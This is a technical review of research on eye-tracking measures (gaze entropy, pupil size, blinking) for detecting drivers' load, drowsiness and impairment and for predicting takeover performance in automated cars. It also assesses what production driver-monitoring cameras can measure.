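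Experiments disagree about how alcohol affects gaze entropy. Shiferaw, Crewther and Downey (2019), in *Gaze entropy measures detect alcohol-induced driver impairment*, gave 22 young adults a moderate dose before they drove a simulator. Stationary entropy rose and transition entropy fell. Hayley, Shiferaw and colleagues (2024), in *Acute methamphetamine and alcohol usage alters gaze behaviour during driving*, gave 20 people a lower dose and found no significant difference from placebo in either measure. But among the participants given alcohol, those with more of it in their blood had higher values of both, which conflicts with the fall in transition entropy in the 2019 study.

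In a third simulator experiment, drivers' gaze narrowed both after drinking and during mental tasks. *A Simulator Dataset to Support the Study of Impaired Driving* (Gideon, Tamura and colleagues, 2025) describes 20 employees of the Toyota Research Institute who drove through a town sober, then again with a blood alcohol level of about 0.10%. The standard deviation of their horizontal gaze fell by 1.0 degrees after drinking. Mental tasks reduced it by 0.5 degrees in the full group of 52 drivers. Because the sober drive always came first, practice or boredom may have contributed to the larger fall. Still, software that looked only for a narrow gaze might classify a drunk driver as one who was busy on the phone.

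Methamphetamine's effects on gaze resembled those of load even more closely. Hayley's participants had lower stationary entropy and higher transition entropy after taking the drug than after a placebo, and many of the Leeds drivers showed the same combination during the 2-back task. The drug also lengthened fixations, but Hayley's participants kept their lane position more steadily than with the placebo. A changed gaze pattern therefore need not mean worse steering, at least on a monotonous simulated highway.

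### Drowsiness and the pupil

Drowsiness tends to shrink the pupil and cognitive load widens it, so a tired driver on the phone might have pupils of ordinary size. Daguet, Bouhassira and Gronfier (2019), in *Baseline Pupil Diameter Is Not a Reliable Biomarker of Subjective Sleepiness*, kept 12 young men awake for 34 hours in very dim light and measured their pupils in darkness every two hours. On average, the pupils shrank the longer the men stayed awake. Pupil size also followed a daily rhythm, largest at about 22:30 and smallest at about 10:30. The daily rhythm of sleepiness peaked at 04:30, so the two rhythms did not match for much of the day.

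Raw pupil size did not correlate with how sleepy the men said they felt. A correlation appeared only when the researchers standardized each measurement against that man's own mean and standard deviation, and it explained just 9% of the variation. *Steady-State Pupil Size Varies with Circadian Phase and Sleep Homeostasis* also reports that pupil size changed during long wakefulness but did not reliably indicate how sleepy people felt.

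Slow oscillations of the pupil may be a better sign. *Standards in Pupillography* describes "sleepiness waves", which appear in darkness when a person is short of sleep but not when they are only physically or mentally exhausted. The standard test takes 11 minutes, and the driver has to stop for it, as *The pupillary light reflex (PLR) as a marker* points out.

*Gaze-based Drowsiness Recognition for Level 3 Automated Driving* (Jang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of drowsiness that a car could measure as it drove. In a simulator, 100 people experienced about 30 minutes of automated motorway driving and rated their sleepiness every five minutes. The ratings had a correlation of 0.52 with pupil variability over the previous five minutes and 0.50 with the vertical spread of gaze. The researchers combined these two measures with fixation duration and eyelid opening, all calculated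 over 60-second windows. Their best classifier identified 75% of drowsy periods and 77% of alert ones. They found 30-second windows usable when speed mattered, but ten-second windows made the measures too sensitive to brief fluctuations.

The classifier only had to separate ratings above 7 on the nine-point scale from ratings below 7. A system in a car would have a harder task, because it would also have to classify the borderline cases. The paper calls the driving Level 3, but the participants had to watch the road, so the results fit a supervising driver better than one who is reading.

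None of them had an added mental task either. In the Leeds experiment, the 2-back task also made pupil size more variable, so a system that relied on variability alone might class a mentally busy driver as a sleepy one. A driver may also alternate between the two states during a drive. According to *Exploring the effect of driver drowsiness on takeover performance during automated driving*, a review of 29 articles, drowsiness tends to increase with time in automation, and other activities relieve it. A driver who suddenly looks more alert may therefore have started another activity, such as using a phone.

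### Stress and demanding screens

Direct evidence on stress is thin, and much of it comes from flying. Arutyunova and colleagues cite a study in which fighter pilots' stationary entropy fell in emergencies, but an emergency also changes what a pilot needs to look at, so the fall may not come from stress. Shiferaw and Downey's sleep-loss paper cites another study, in which anxiety raised transition entropy in simulated flight. Hard mental tasks usually cause some stress as well, so load and stress are hard to separate even in an experiment.

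A screen can place visual as well as mental demands on a driver. Psychologists call the visual demand of a task perceptual load. In *Establishing gaze markers of perceptual load during multi-target visual search* (Harris, Eayrs and Lavie, 2023), a team led from University College London (UCL) had 42 people search a screen of 20 coloured shapes in two experiments. Every L was a target in the easy condition, but only certain combinations of shape and colour counted in the demanding one, so the same screens required closer inspection. People marked a target by looking at it for half a second. They also pressed a key when they heard a tone, which stood in for a takeover request.

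In the first experiment, people took 587 milliseconds to respond to the tone during the demanding search and 549 during the easy one. Their fixations on non-targets averaged 324 milliseconds in the demanding search and 222 in the easy one. Saccades were shorter in the demanding search only in the second experiment, which had fewer targets. A classifier using fixation duration and saccade size identified the type of search in 74% of trials in the first experiment and 69% in the second, compared with 50% for guessing. With a single fixation, it was right only 58% of the time.

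UKRI's *Study tracks attention levels of drivers using auto-pilot mode*, an announcement by the British research funder, presents the work as a way to detect drivers' attention. Jaguar Land Rover helped to fund the research. However, the participants rested their chins on a support while a tracker recorded their eyes 500 times a second, and none of them drove or sat in a car. The experiments show that fixations can reveal how closely someone is examining a screen, though Harris and colleagues note that reading and other activities also affect fixation length.

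The kind of load may matter as much as the amount. Harris and colleagues cite evidence that a demanding visual task makes people less likely to notice other things, while holding words in memory can make them easier to distract. Both kinds widen the pupil, so pupil size alone would not show which one a driver is experiencing.

### What combining signals can add

Measuring two signals can help tell causes apart if those causes affect the signals differently. In Gideon and colleagues' data, both alcohol and mental tasks narrowed the gaze, but only the mental tasks clearly widened the pupil. Software could use pupil size to distinguish alcohol from mental load, although the widening was just 0.07 mm, which a small change in light could hide. Vertical gaze could help distinguish drowsiness from mental load. Pupil variability rose with both, but vertical gaze spread out as people grew sleepier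 in the Level 3 simulator and narrowed during the 2-back task at Leeds.

Combining signals helps much less when one outside cause changes them all. Suppose a dark lorry pulls in ahead. It fills much of the view, so the driver's gaze narrows, and it dims the scene, so her pupils widen. Both changes are also signs of load, although the lorry alone may have caused them. A forward-facing camera could help here. *EyeCue* (2026) argues that eye tracking alone lacks context, so it combines the driver's gaze with video of the road scene.

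Researchers also need to test a combined classifier on people it was not trained on, because it may have learned to recognise individuals instead of load, as Smit's pupil classifier probably did. Adding signals can make this worse by giving the classifier more ways to identify someone.

Harris and colleagues trained and tested a separate classifier for each person. This fairly tests a system tuned to its owner, but such a system would need labelled examples of each driver doing easy and demanding tasks. Jang and colleagues kept each participant's data entirely in either the training set or the test set, which better indicates how a system would perform with a new driver. But they appear to have chosen their four measures using everyone's data, so their result may still slightly overstate performance. It also comes from one simulator and one kind of road.

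### Personal baselines and population thresholds

A population threshold works from the first minute of the first drive, but its errors keep affecting the same people. A driver with naturally wide pupils might get an alarm on most trips, while one with narrow pupils might never get one. A personal baseline avoids this by comparing each driver's readings with their own usual readings.

Software could start with the population average and give more weight to the driver's own readings as they accumulate. For stationary entropy, the Leeds data gave standard deviations of about 0.14 between drivers and 0.07 between one driver's undistracted two-minute stretches. If those stretches are independent and the road stays similar, the best weight for the driver's own average after *n* stretches is

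*n* / (*n* + (0.07/0.14)²) = *n* / (*n* + 0.25).

After one stretch, the driver's own score already gets 80% of the weight. If she scored 0.30 in that stretch and the population average is 0.474, her estimated baseline is 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.474, or about 0.33.

It is much harder to know whether she was distracted during those two minutes. If she was already on the phone, the software would treat her distracted gaze as normal and might miss later calls. Her baseline would also differ between town and motorway, as the Harman results show. A baseline for pupil size would need to allow for the light and perhaps the time of day. Daguet and colleagues could calculate each man's average from the whole 34 hours, but a car has only the driving it has already recorded.

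### How many alarms would be right?

Suppose a detector gives an alarm in 80% of the minutes when load is high (its sensitivity) and no alarm in 80% of the other minutes (its specificity). If it checks a driver in 1,000 separate minutes and load is high in 100 of them, it gives 80 correct alarms, plus false alarms in 20% of the other 900 minutes, or 180. Only 80 of its 260 alarms, about 31%, are correct.

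In general, if high load is present a share *b* of the time,

share of alarms that are right = (*b* × sensitivity) / (*b* × sensitivity + (1 − *b*) × (1 − specificity)).

The result depends heavily on *b*. If drivers were under high load 30% of the time, 63% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. Jang and colleagues' drowsiness classifier has a sensitivity of 75.2% and a specificity of 77.4%. About 27% of its alarms would be correct if drivers were drowsy 10% of the time, and about 6% if they were drowsy 2% of the time.

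Raising specificity helps most. If high load is present 10% of the time and sensitivity is still 80%, specificity would need to be about 91% for half the alarms to be right, and about 99% for nine in ten to be right.

A carmaker could also trigger an alarm only when two detectors agree. If each has 80% sensitivity and specificity and their errors are independent, both respond in 64% of high-load minutes and 4% of the others. About 64% of alarms would then be correct, but the system would miss more than a third of high-load minutes. The gain is smaller if the errors are not independent, for example when a lorry ahead or a change in the light causes errors in both detectors at once.

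Whether 31% is good enough depends on what the car does with the alarm. Drivers would probably soon ignore a warning sound that was wrong about two times out of three. Harris and colleagues suggest that the car instead issue its takeover request earlier when the driver seems absorbed in a screen. If the alarm was wrong, the driver would then lose only a few seconds of automated driving. This would work only if the car could detect early enough that the driver would need to take over.

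## Do these signals predict how well a driver takes over?

The evidence so far suggests that these signals only weakly predict how well a driver takes over. In the Leeds hands-off experiment, the 2-back task changed where drivers looked but hardly changed how they braked. Collisions in the same drives were more likely after a driver's gaze had been wide and erratic, but the task narrowed most drivers' gaze. A system that warned only drivers under load might therefore miss those most likely to crash, at least when the car ahead brakes.

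To predict takeovers from an eye signal that measures load, a carmaker needs the signal to change with load and load to make takeovers worse. Suppose a signal has a correlation of 0.5 with load, and load has a correlation of 0.2 with the time drivers take to respond. If the signal is related to response time only through load, their correlation is 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1, and the signal explains 1% of the variation in response times. An eye signal could also predict takeovers for reasons unrelated to load, so some researchers have compared signals directly with takeover performance.

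### A hard task, but almost unchanged braking

Goodridge and colleagues analysed 241 takeovers by 37 drivers in which the car ahead braked. In the half minute before the takeover request, the 2-back task nearly halved the spread of drivers' horizontal gaze, from a standard deviation of 10.0 degrees to 5.4. That is about twice the reduction that earlier studies found in manual driving. But the task had no consistent or substantial effect on when drivers braked or put their hands on the wheel, how hard they braked, or how steadily they kept their lane afterwards.

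The 2-back task could still have had a small effect. Based on the fitted model, drivers in the 3-second events braked an estimated 0.01 seconds earlier after the task, with a 95% range from about 0.11 seconds earlier to 0.10 seconds later. A car at 70 mph covers about 3 metres in 0.1 seconds. The steering result is less certain, because the task could have changed the standard deviation of lane position by about 10 cm in either direction.

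The time budget had clearer effects. The table gives the model's averages without the 2-back task.

| Measure | 3-second budget | 5-second budget | Size of difference (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first brake | 1.16 s | 1.28 s | 0.13 s (0.02 to 0.24) |
| Time to hands on wheel | 1.29 s | 1.43 s | 0.14 s (−0.02 to 0.30) |
| Average deceleration | 3.22 m/s² | 1.70 m/s² | 1.52 m/s² (1.14 to 1.88) |
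| Variation in lane position | 36 cm | 25 cm | 11 cm (2 to 20) |
| Spread of horizontal gaze afterwards | 10.6° | 9.6° | 0.9° (0.0 to 1.8) |

The difference in deceleration is weak evidence about the drivers, since a car that brakes harder forces the driver behind to do the same. The difference in braking time may also be partly an artefact, because the researchers left out takeovers that ended in a collision. These all happened in 3-second events and mostly involved slow braking. If about half of all the critical takeovers had a 3-second budget, including the collisions would raise the average braking time in those events to roughly 1.27 seconds, almost the same as in the 5-second events.

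Other experiments show that drivers respond faster when they have less time. Goodridge and colleagues cite two meta-analyses in which response time rose by 0.27 and 0.33 seconds for every extra second drivers had. In their own data, the increase was only about 0.06 seconds. They suggest that the meta-analyses found a larger effect because they included higher levels of automation, where drivers don't have to watch the road.

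Load did change one measure of steering, but the direction depended on how much time drivers had. After the 2-back task, average sideways acceleration was lower when drivers had 3 seconds (0.21 m/s² compared with 0.26) and higher by the same amount when they had 5. The researchers suggest that undistracted drivers in the shorter events tried to swerve while loaded drivers just braked, and that in the longer events loaded drivers decided late and then steered more sharply. Both explanations are possible, but the researchers proposed them after seeing the result. A monitoring system could hardly use an effect that reverses with the time available.

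Some drivers' gaze may also have stayed narrow after the task ended. In the half minute after the takeover, the average horizontal spread was about 0.8 degrees smaller following the 2-back drive, with a 90% probability that the true effect was a reduction. The effect varied greatly between drivers and tended to be larger in older ones. A narrow gaze could matter when a driver must check a mirror before changing lanes, although it did no visible harm in these takeovers.

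### Why practised reactions might survive load

Goodridge and colleagues explain the unchanged braking with the cognitive control hypothesis, which Engström and colleagues proposed in 2017 for manual driving. According to this hypothesis, people do the well-practised parts of driving automatically, through strong pathways in the brain. Unfamiliar or uncertain parts need cognitive control, which means deliberately directing attention and action. A mental task competes with driving only for cognitive control, so load should impair the unfamiliar or uncertain parts but not the practised ones.

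Braking behind a slowing car may well be a practised reaction. As the gap closes, the image of the car ahead grows quickly, which researchers call looming. Insects, birds and mammals all have visual systems that detect looming and can trigger a rapid response. In the Leeds experiment, drivers used the pedals in 84% of the critical takeovers. A lane change, however, requires the driver to check the traffic, choose a gap and decide when to move.

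The Leeds result fits the hypothesis but doesn't test it, since every emergency required much the same reaction. The design also helped loaded drivers, because a tone alerted them and the digits stopped when it sounded. If the woman in the opening example doesn't hang up on her brother, she has to brake while he is still talking. If the automation fails silently, she also has to notice the brake lights without an alert. Load might delay her in either case without contradicting the Leeds result.

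A takeover that requires a lane change would be a better test. In *Effects of cognitive and visual loads on driving performance after take-over request*, Choi, Sato and colleagues (2020) compared driving with no side task, an easy one and a difficult one. Goodridge and colleagues report that each step up in memory load added 300 milliseconds to the time drivers took to cross into the next lane after they began steering around an obstacle. Going from no task to the difficult one would therefore add about 0.6 seconds, during which a car at 70 mph travels 19 metres.

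This result supports the hypothesis only weakly. If load slows the decision to change lanes, drivers should start steering later, but Choi's team found no consistent effect on response time. The delay came after drivers had begun to turn the wheel, so they may have been hesitating or steering more gently. Load also had no consistent effect on the several other measures in the study. In a similar experiment by Wu and colleagues, memory load affected neither when drivers began to steer nor how steadily they steered afterwards.

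Findings on anticipation fit the hypothesis better. A driver who anticipates acts on early cues, such as brake lights several cars ahead, before the danger reaches her. According to He, DeGuzman and Donmez, experienced drivers look at such cues for longer than novices do, and distracted drivers look at them for less time. In a 2025 study of Level 2 driving that Goodridge and colleagues cite, Sun and He found that load delayed drivers' preparation for hazards. Working out what several cars are about to do takes more thought than reacting to one that is already looming.

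By contrast, Choi's team also found that drivers who took over faster reported higher workload. The team interpreted this as a sign that feeling loaded made drivers more aware of danger. But watching the road closely may have made drivers both respond faster and feel more loaded, so the correlation doesn't show that load helps.

### Level 3 takeovers are slower under load

Load has more often harmed takeovers in Level 3 experiments, where drivers may have to work out what is happening before they act. In *Impact of Multi-Dimensional Cognitive Demands on Takeover Performance, Physiological and Eye-tracking Measures*, Wang, Shi and colleagues studied 42 drivers in a simulator. Each driver went through 21 takeovers, with 10 seconds' warning before the automation switched off. They had to leave by an exit ramp, change lanes around an accident or slow down for fog. Beforehand, they did a memory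 task, worked on a spatial puzzle, counted backwards from 3,000 or had no task.

Takeover time rose with the workload drivers reported on the NASA-TLX. For each extra point on its scale of 1 to 21, takeover time increased by 0.07 seconds more during counting than during the memory tasks. Drivers who feel equally busy may therefore respond at different speeds, depending on what they are doing. Higher ratings also went with lower speeds and gentler sideways acceleration after the takeover, possibly because loaded drivers were being careful.

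Drivers gave these ratings after each takeover. The researchers asked them to consider only the period before the request, but someone who had just struggled with a takeover might still remember the whole drive as more demanding.

Other experiments also found poorer control. In Melnicuk, Thompson and colleagues' *Effect of cognitive load on drivers state and task performance* (2021), lane keeping took longer to settle after higher load, and driving took up to 22 seconds to return to normal. This seems to conflict with the Leeds result for steering, although that result was too uncertain to rule out a moderate effect. *Effects of non driving related task attributes on takeover quality* compared nine side tasks. More mentally demanding tasks were associated with poorer control of speed and steering, while most of the tasks' visual and physical demands had no significant effect.

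In many experiments, however, the demanding task also takes the driver's eyes off the road. In *Driver Takeover Performance Under Different Driving Contexts and Non-Driving Tasks* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), 18 people listened to music, watched videos, or read news and summarised it aloud. Takeovers were generally slower after reading than after music, and slower in town than on a highway. Part of the delay after reading was probably the time drivers needed to look up. Some of the comparisons included only 12 people, so the size of the effects is very uncertain.

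### Predicting collisions from the eyes

Eye signals might predict who will crash, even if load matters little in an emergency stop. Goodridge, Gonçalves and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing data imbalance correction methods and gaze entropy for collision prediction*, tested this with data from the Leeds drives. They used three measurements from the two minutes before each takeover request: stationary gaze entropy, gaze transition entropy and average pupil diameter.

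Of 294 critical takeovers, 29 ended in a collision. All 29 were in the 3-second events, about one in five of which ended in a crash. Drivers who crashed first braked after 1.71 seconds on average, compared with 1.24 seconds for the rest. Sixteen collisions happened in drives without the 2-back task and 13 in drives with it, so there was no sign that load made crashes more likely.

Because collisions were rare, a model that always predicted a safe takeover would be right 90% of the time but useless as a warning. Some researchers therefore rebalance the data before training a model. They can delete safe takeovers until the two groups are the same size, or duplicate collisions. A third method, SMOTE, creates artificial collisions whose measurements lie between those of real ones. If two similar collisions had transition entropies 0.4 and 1.0 standard deviations above average, SMOTE might add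 one at 0.7.

The researchers trained models on four-fifths of the takeovers and tested them on the rest. They used ordinary logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a collision, and a penalised version that shrinks the influence of less useful measurements. A ranking score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a score of 1 means the model gave every collision a higher risk than every safe takeover.

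| Training data | Accuracy, ordinary | Ranking score, ordinary | Accuracy, penalised | Ranking score, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 76% | 0.73 | 91% | 0.70 |
| SMOTE | 9% | 0.76 | 71% | 0.75 |
| Safe takeovers deleted | 14% | 0.67 | 61% | 0.63 |
| Collisions duplicated | 9% | 0.70 | 83% | 0.72 |

The 91% score is hardly better than a model would get by always predicting a safe takeover, which is about 91% on this test set. A model that always predicted an unsafe takeover would score about 9%. Both figures appear in the table, so some of these models may have made the same prediction for nearly every driver.

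Goodridge and colleagues conclude that rebalancing did more harm than good. The data had about nine safe takeovers for every collision before rebalancing and one afterwards, so the model's estimated odds of a collision were about nine times too high. A driver with a true risk of 5% would appear to have a risk of about 32%. The researchers counted any risk of 10% or more as high, so a model trained on rebalanced data could flag almost every driver. Dividing the odds by nine would correct most of this error, and the ranking scores, which don't depend on the cut-off, changed much less. Rebalancing therefore looks unhelpful here, but less harmful than the fall in accuracy suggests.

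A bigger problem is that the test set contained only about five or six collisions. With so few, a ranking score of 0.73 has a standard error of about 0.12, so the model may have been only slightly better than guessing. All 38 drivers also appeared in the training data, so the model might do worse with new drivers.

### Erratic gaze, not load, went with collisions

In the ordinary model trained on unchanged data, a driver with average values on all three measurements had a collision risk of about 6.5%. The risk rose to about 14% if transition entropy was one standard deviation higher, and to about 20% if stationary entropy was also one standard deviation higher. Pupil diameter made no detectable difference, and neither did stationary entropy when transition entropy was average.

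Load produces almost the reverse pattern. The 2-back task widened the pupils and lowered stationary entropy in most drivers, and it slightly lowered transition entropy on average. Pupil size and stationary entropy tracked load best in the Leeds experiment, but by themselves they did little to predict collisions. Transition entropy was more useful for predicting them, even though it tracked load poorly.

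Goodridge and colleagues suggest that drivers with high transition entropy were hypervigilant, searching so anxiously for threats that they scanned inefficiently. The researchers did not measure anxiety, and a simpler explanation is that drivers who looked around more were more likely to be looking elsewhere when the car ahead braked. Gaze data from the last second before the takeover request would help distinguish between these explanations, but the model used averages over two minutes.

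The finding needs replication before it is used to design an alarm. The researchers fitted seven effects to a training set with only about 23 collisions, and the two key effects were modestly significant (p = 0.029 and 0.033). Louw and Merat had earlier found erratic fixation patterns among drivers who collided in their simulator, which gives the finding some support.

### A wide gaze may also mean better awareness

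*Exploring the Relationship Between Drivers' Stationary Gaze Entropy and Situation Awareness* (Ding, Murzello and colleagues, 2024) links higher stationary entropy with better situation awareness, which means perceiving what is around you, understanding it and predicting what it will do next. In a simulator, 48 people each went through eight Level 3 drives in which a hazard, such as a stopped car or debris, appeared a few seconds after a takeover alert. Drivers then answered two questions about the drive, which gave a situation awareness score between 0 and 2.

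The researchers calculated entropy from the time drivers spent looking at six regions, in three periods. Entropy in the 10 seconds before the alert was not significantly related to the scores, and neither was entropy between the alert and the moment the driver noticed the hazard. Entropy after that moment explained 94.9% of the variation in scores.

The reported statistics imply that the regression behind that percentage had only five data points, apparently one for each possible score. Averaging many drives into five groups removes most of the differences between drivers, so the result doesn't mean that entropy could estimate an individual's awareness nearly that accurately. The fitted line also rises only slightly, from about 0.97 bits of entropy at a score of 0 to 1.07 bits at a score of 2, when the maximum for six regions is 2.58 bits.

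The relation is also of limited use because it was not significant before the driver had found the hazard, which is when a car must assess her readiness. Once she has seen the hazard, a wide gaze could show that she is checking the mirrors for a way around it. In the Leeds drives, by contrast, a wide and irregular gaze before the takeover request was associated with more collisions.

### From eye movements to takeover time

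Wang's team also tested which eye measures changed with load in their Level 3 drives. As their workload ratings rose, drivers made more fixations and more saccades, and the saccades became smaller. Pupil area did not rise with the ratings, although it was larger during the spatial puzzle than without a task. The lack of a rise is weak evidence against pupil size as a measure of load, because the analysis accounted separately for the type of task, which would already account for much of the difference between having a task and having none.

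*Exploring How Physio-Psychological States Affect Drivers' Takeover Performance in Conditional Automated Vehicles*, by Wang, Wang and colleagues, appears to use the same experiment. It estimated both links together with a structural equation model, which splits the relations between measurements into a network of paths. The model's eye measure combined pupil area with the rates of fixations and saccades. The study found no direct path from this measure to takeover time or quality. The connections were indirect, through drivers' reported workload and trust in the car.

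The eye measure was only very weakly linked to takeover time through workload. A rise of one standard deviation in the eye measure went with a rise of 0.08 standard deviations in workload, and a rise of one standard deviation in workload went with a rise of 0.202 standard deviations in takeover time. The product is about 0.016. The link through trust was stronger, at 0.29 × 0.137, or about 0.04. Drivers who trusted the automation more took over more slowly but controlled the car slightly better afterwards. A system that predicts slow takeovers from eye activity might therefore be detecting trust in the automation more than mental effort.

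This kind of model can't prove causation, and one of its six measures of fit fell below the range the paper lists as acceptable. Wang and colleagues also report that takeover time and quality were not related in their data. A driver who responds quickly may still steer badly, so a readiness estimate based on response time alone would miss takeover quality.

### How many observations are 102 drivers?

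A larger Level 3 experiment also directly compared gaze with takeovers, but other researchers have criticised its statistics. In *Psychophysiological responses to takeover requests in conditionally automated driving*, Du, Yang and Zhou asked 102 university students to take over eight times each, with either 4 or 7 seconds' warning. Equipment faults and motion sickness reduced the number of usable takeovers to 683. The students did memory tasks on a tablet, and the harder one reduced the time they spent looking at the road.

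After the takeover request, drivers blinked less when they had 4 seconds to respond than when they had 7, which the researchers interpret as greater attention to an urgent event. The difficulty of the memory task did not significantly affect blinking, so blinking seemed to depend more on time pressure than on earlier load.

Goodridge and colleagues object that the statistics imply a sample of more than 500 when only 102 people took part. Someone who blinks a lot will probably do so in every takeover, so treating eight takeovers by one person as independent evidence makes the results look more certain than they are. They add that the difference in blinking was only about one blink in 30 seconds.

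The criticism seems too strong for the blink result. Du, Yang and Zhou used a model that allows for differences between people, and such a model can correctly have more than 500 degrees of freedom when each person experiences every condition. They may still have understated the uncertainty if they assumed that a shorter warning affects everyone equally. But they also compared blinking second by second, apparently using one value per person in each condition, and found clear reductions two and four seconds after the request.

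The objection is more serious for the link between gaze and takeover performance. Drivers whose gaze was more spread out after the takeover request rated their own takeovers slightly lower, with a correlation of −0.09. A correlation that small would not be significant among 102 independent people, so the analysis must have counted each takeover separately. Even if the correlation is real, gaze spread explained less than 1% of the variation in the ratings, and drivers may judge their own takeovers poorly.

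In a companion paper, *Evaluating Effects of Cognitive Load, Takeover Request Lead Time*, Du, Kim and colleagues (2020) found that drivers were less ready to take over and performed worse with high load, a short warning and heavy oncoming traffic. With low load, drivers responded faster when oncoming traffic was heavy. These results support a link between load and poor takeovers, though a harder tablet task also keeps drivers' eyes off the road for longer.

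### What a readiness estimate could claim

Driver readiness depends on the event as well as the driver. In the Leeds drives, nobody crashed when they had 5 seconds to respond, regardless of what their eyes had been doing, but about a fifth of the events that allowed only 3 seconds ended in a collision. A display that rated a driver "80% ready" would therefore mean little unless it also specified the kind of event.

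When a driver has to stop suddenly behind another car, and a tone alerts her while her eyes are on the road, the evidence gives no reason to expect a worse takeover if she is on the phone. Giving her more time would probably help more than measuring her load. An erratic gaze might be a reason to expect a worse takeover if other experiments confirm its link with collisions.

High load is a plausible reason for caution when a takeover requires a lane change, but the results disagree too much to quantify the risk. Requesting the takeover earlier when load is high, as Harris and colleagues suggest, would be reasonable. For a Level 3 request with 10 seconds' warning, a load estimate might help predict a somewhat slower response, especially if the car could also detect what the driver was doing.

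A driver's load may matter most when a Level 2 system fails without an alert. Sun and He's results on anticipation suggest this, but the experiments that compared eye signals with takeovers all used an alert. A carmaker therefore can't tell from them whether a signal that failed to predict braking after an alert would predict how well a driver responds without one.

Any claim of very high readiness would also need far more data. Some researchers define a driver as ready if the chance of avoiding a collision meets a threshold such as 99%. The Leeds experiment had roughly 147 takeovers with a 5-second budget and no collisions. Even if the takeovers were independent, the true collision rate could still be as high as 2%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate was below 1% would take about 300 takeovers without a collision, all in the same kind of event and with drivers in the same state.

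## Can the camera in a production car measure these signals?

A production camera can probably track a driver's gaze well enough to calculate stationary gaze entropy. It can measure average pupil diameter only roughly, and it will mostly miss small changes in saccade speed. Carmakers have little regulatory reason to measure more, because European and UN rules and Euro NCAP's safety rating mainly concern whether the driver is awake and looking at the road.

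### How the camera finds the pupil and the line of gaze

The camera usually sits on the steering column, in the dashboard or near the rear-view mirror. Small lamps illuminate the driver's face with near-infrared light, which people barely see, so the lamps hardly affect pupil size. A filter in front of the sensor blocks most other light, so the camera gets a similar picture by day and by night.

Software first finds the face, then the eyes, then the pupils. A pupil usually appears as a dark disc because little of the light that enters it returns to the camera. The software fits an ellipse to the edge of this disc. The lamps leave small bright reflections on the cornea, the clear front of the eye. When the eye turns, the centre of the pupil moves relative to these reflections. The software combines this shift with the direction of the head to estimate the line of gaze, then uses a model of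 the cabin to work out whether that line meets the windscreen, a mirror or a screen.

Research glasses work in much the same way, but from a few centimetres away. A camera 3 cm from the eye with a 50-degree view covers a strip about 28 mm wide, so even at 400 pixels across, each pixel covers 0.07 mm. The glasses also move with the head, so their distance from the eye hardly changes. Laboratory trackers stand farther away, but they can use a lens with a narrow view if a chin rest keeps the head still. They are often faster too. In the main saccade experiments they recorded 500 or 1,000 images a second, while the driver-facing camera at Leeds recorded 60.

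The camera in a production car needs a wide field of view because drivers differ in height and sit in different positions. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026), part of a European safety rating for new cars, requires driver monitoring to work for everyone from small women to tall men in all suitable seating positions. Because the view is wide, each eye fills only a small part of the image.

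### Half a millimetre per pixel

Suppose the camera is 1,280 pixels wide, has a 50-degree view and sits 70 cm from the driver's eyes. It covers a width of 2 × 70 × tan 25°, or about 65 cm, so each pixel covers about half a millimetre. A 4 mm pupil is about 8 pixels wide, and a dilation of 0.2 mm is about 0.4 of a pixel. Radhakrishnan and colleagues cite earlier work in which load raised average pupil diameter by at most 11%, which for a 4 mm pupil is 0.44 mm, or less than one pixel.

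Software can detect changes smaller than a pixel because the pupil covers only part of each pixel along its edge. If it covers 40% of a pixel, that pixel's brightness is about 40% of the way from the iris's brightness to the pupil's. The software can use this to locate the edge within each pixel, then fit an ellipse to all the edge points. A pupil 8 pixels wide has about 24 edge points. If each has a random error of 0.3 pixels, the longest axis of the ellipse has a typical error of about 0.2 pixels, or 0.1 mm. In a single image, that is about half the size of the dilation.

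Averaging over many images reduces the random error further. At 60 images a second, averaging one second of data would reduce an error of 0.1 mm to 0.1/√60, or about 0.01 mm, if the errors were independent. They probably aren't, because the eye hardly moves between images and the same pixels tend to produce the same error. If one second contains only six independent measurements, the error is 0.04 mm, still small enough to detect a dilation of 0.2 mm.

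Averaging pupil size over one second delays the signal by half a second. This delay hardly matters during a long phone call, but it matters more for the phasic dilation after a takeover request, which lasts only about two seconds. If that dilation rises and falls smoothly with a peak of 0.2 mm, a two-second average would show at most about 0.13 mm of it.

Averaging doesn't reduce errors that persist. If the driver leans 3.3 cm closer to the camera, her 4.0 mm pupil looks as large as a 4.2 mm pupil did before, and she may stay in that position for the rest of the drive. Software can estimate her distance from the size of her face, or it can compare the pupil with the iris, which is about 12 mm wide and doesn't change size. But the iris is only about 23 pixels across in this example, so misjudging its width by half a pixel would shift the estimated pupil diameter by nearly 0.09 mm.

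### Seeing the pupil from an angle

When an eye turns away from the camera, its round pupil looks narrower in the direction of the turn. At 30 degrees, a 4 mm pupil looks about 3.5 mm wide (4 × cos 30°). The apparent loss of half a millimetre is more than twice the dilation in the example.

Software can correct for this by measuring the longest axis of the ellipse, which stays close to the true diameter. It can also divide the apparent width by the cosine of the viewing angle, but this requires an accurate angle. If it used an angle of 25 degrees instead of the true 30, it would calculate a diameter of 3.82 mm, an error almost as large as the dilation. The cornea also bends light, so the pupil's apparent shape departs slightly from the cosine rule, and more accurate methods use a model of the eye.

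A poor correction for viewing angle could hide the effect of load. A camera on the steering column might face the eye directly when the driver checks her instruments, but see it from 20 degrees below when she watches the road. Without correction, a 4 mm pupil would then appear only about 3.8 mm high each time she looked up. In the Leeds hands-off experiment, drivers probably looked down less during the 2-back task, so a camera that measured only the pupil's height would have recorded more of these reduced values under load. This would have offset part of the real dilation.

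### Sunglasses, eyelids, sunlight and rough roads

Light from the camera's lamps passes through a driver's glasses twice, on the way to the eye and back. If the lenses transmit 70% of the light, about half remains after both passes; if they transmit 15%, about 2% remains. Euro NCAP requires monitoring to work with lenses that transmit more than 70%. With lenses that transmit less than 15%, the car may instead warn the driver within ten seconds that monitoring isn't working. Both limits apply at the camera's wavelength, so sunglasses that look dark to a person may be nearly clear to the camera.

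"Working" here means detecting the states the protocol covers, such as a long look away or closed eyes. Software may be able to detect these in an image that is too dim and noisy for measuring a 0.2 mm change in pupil size.

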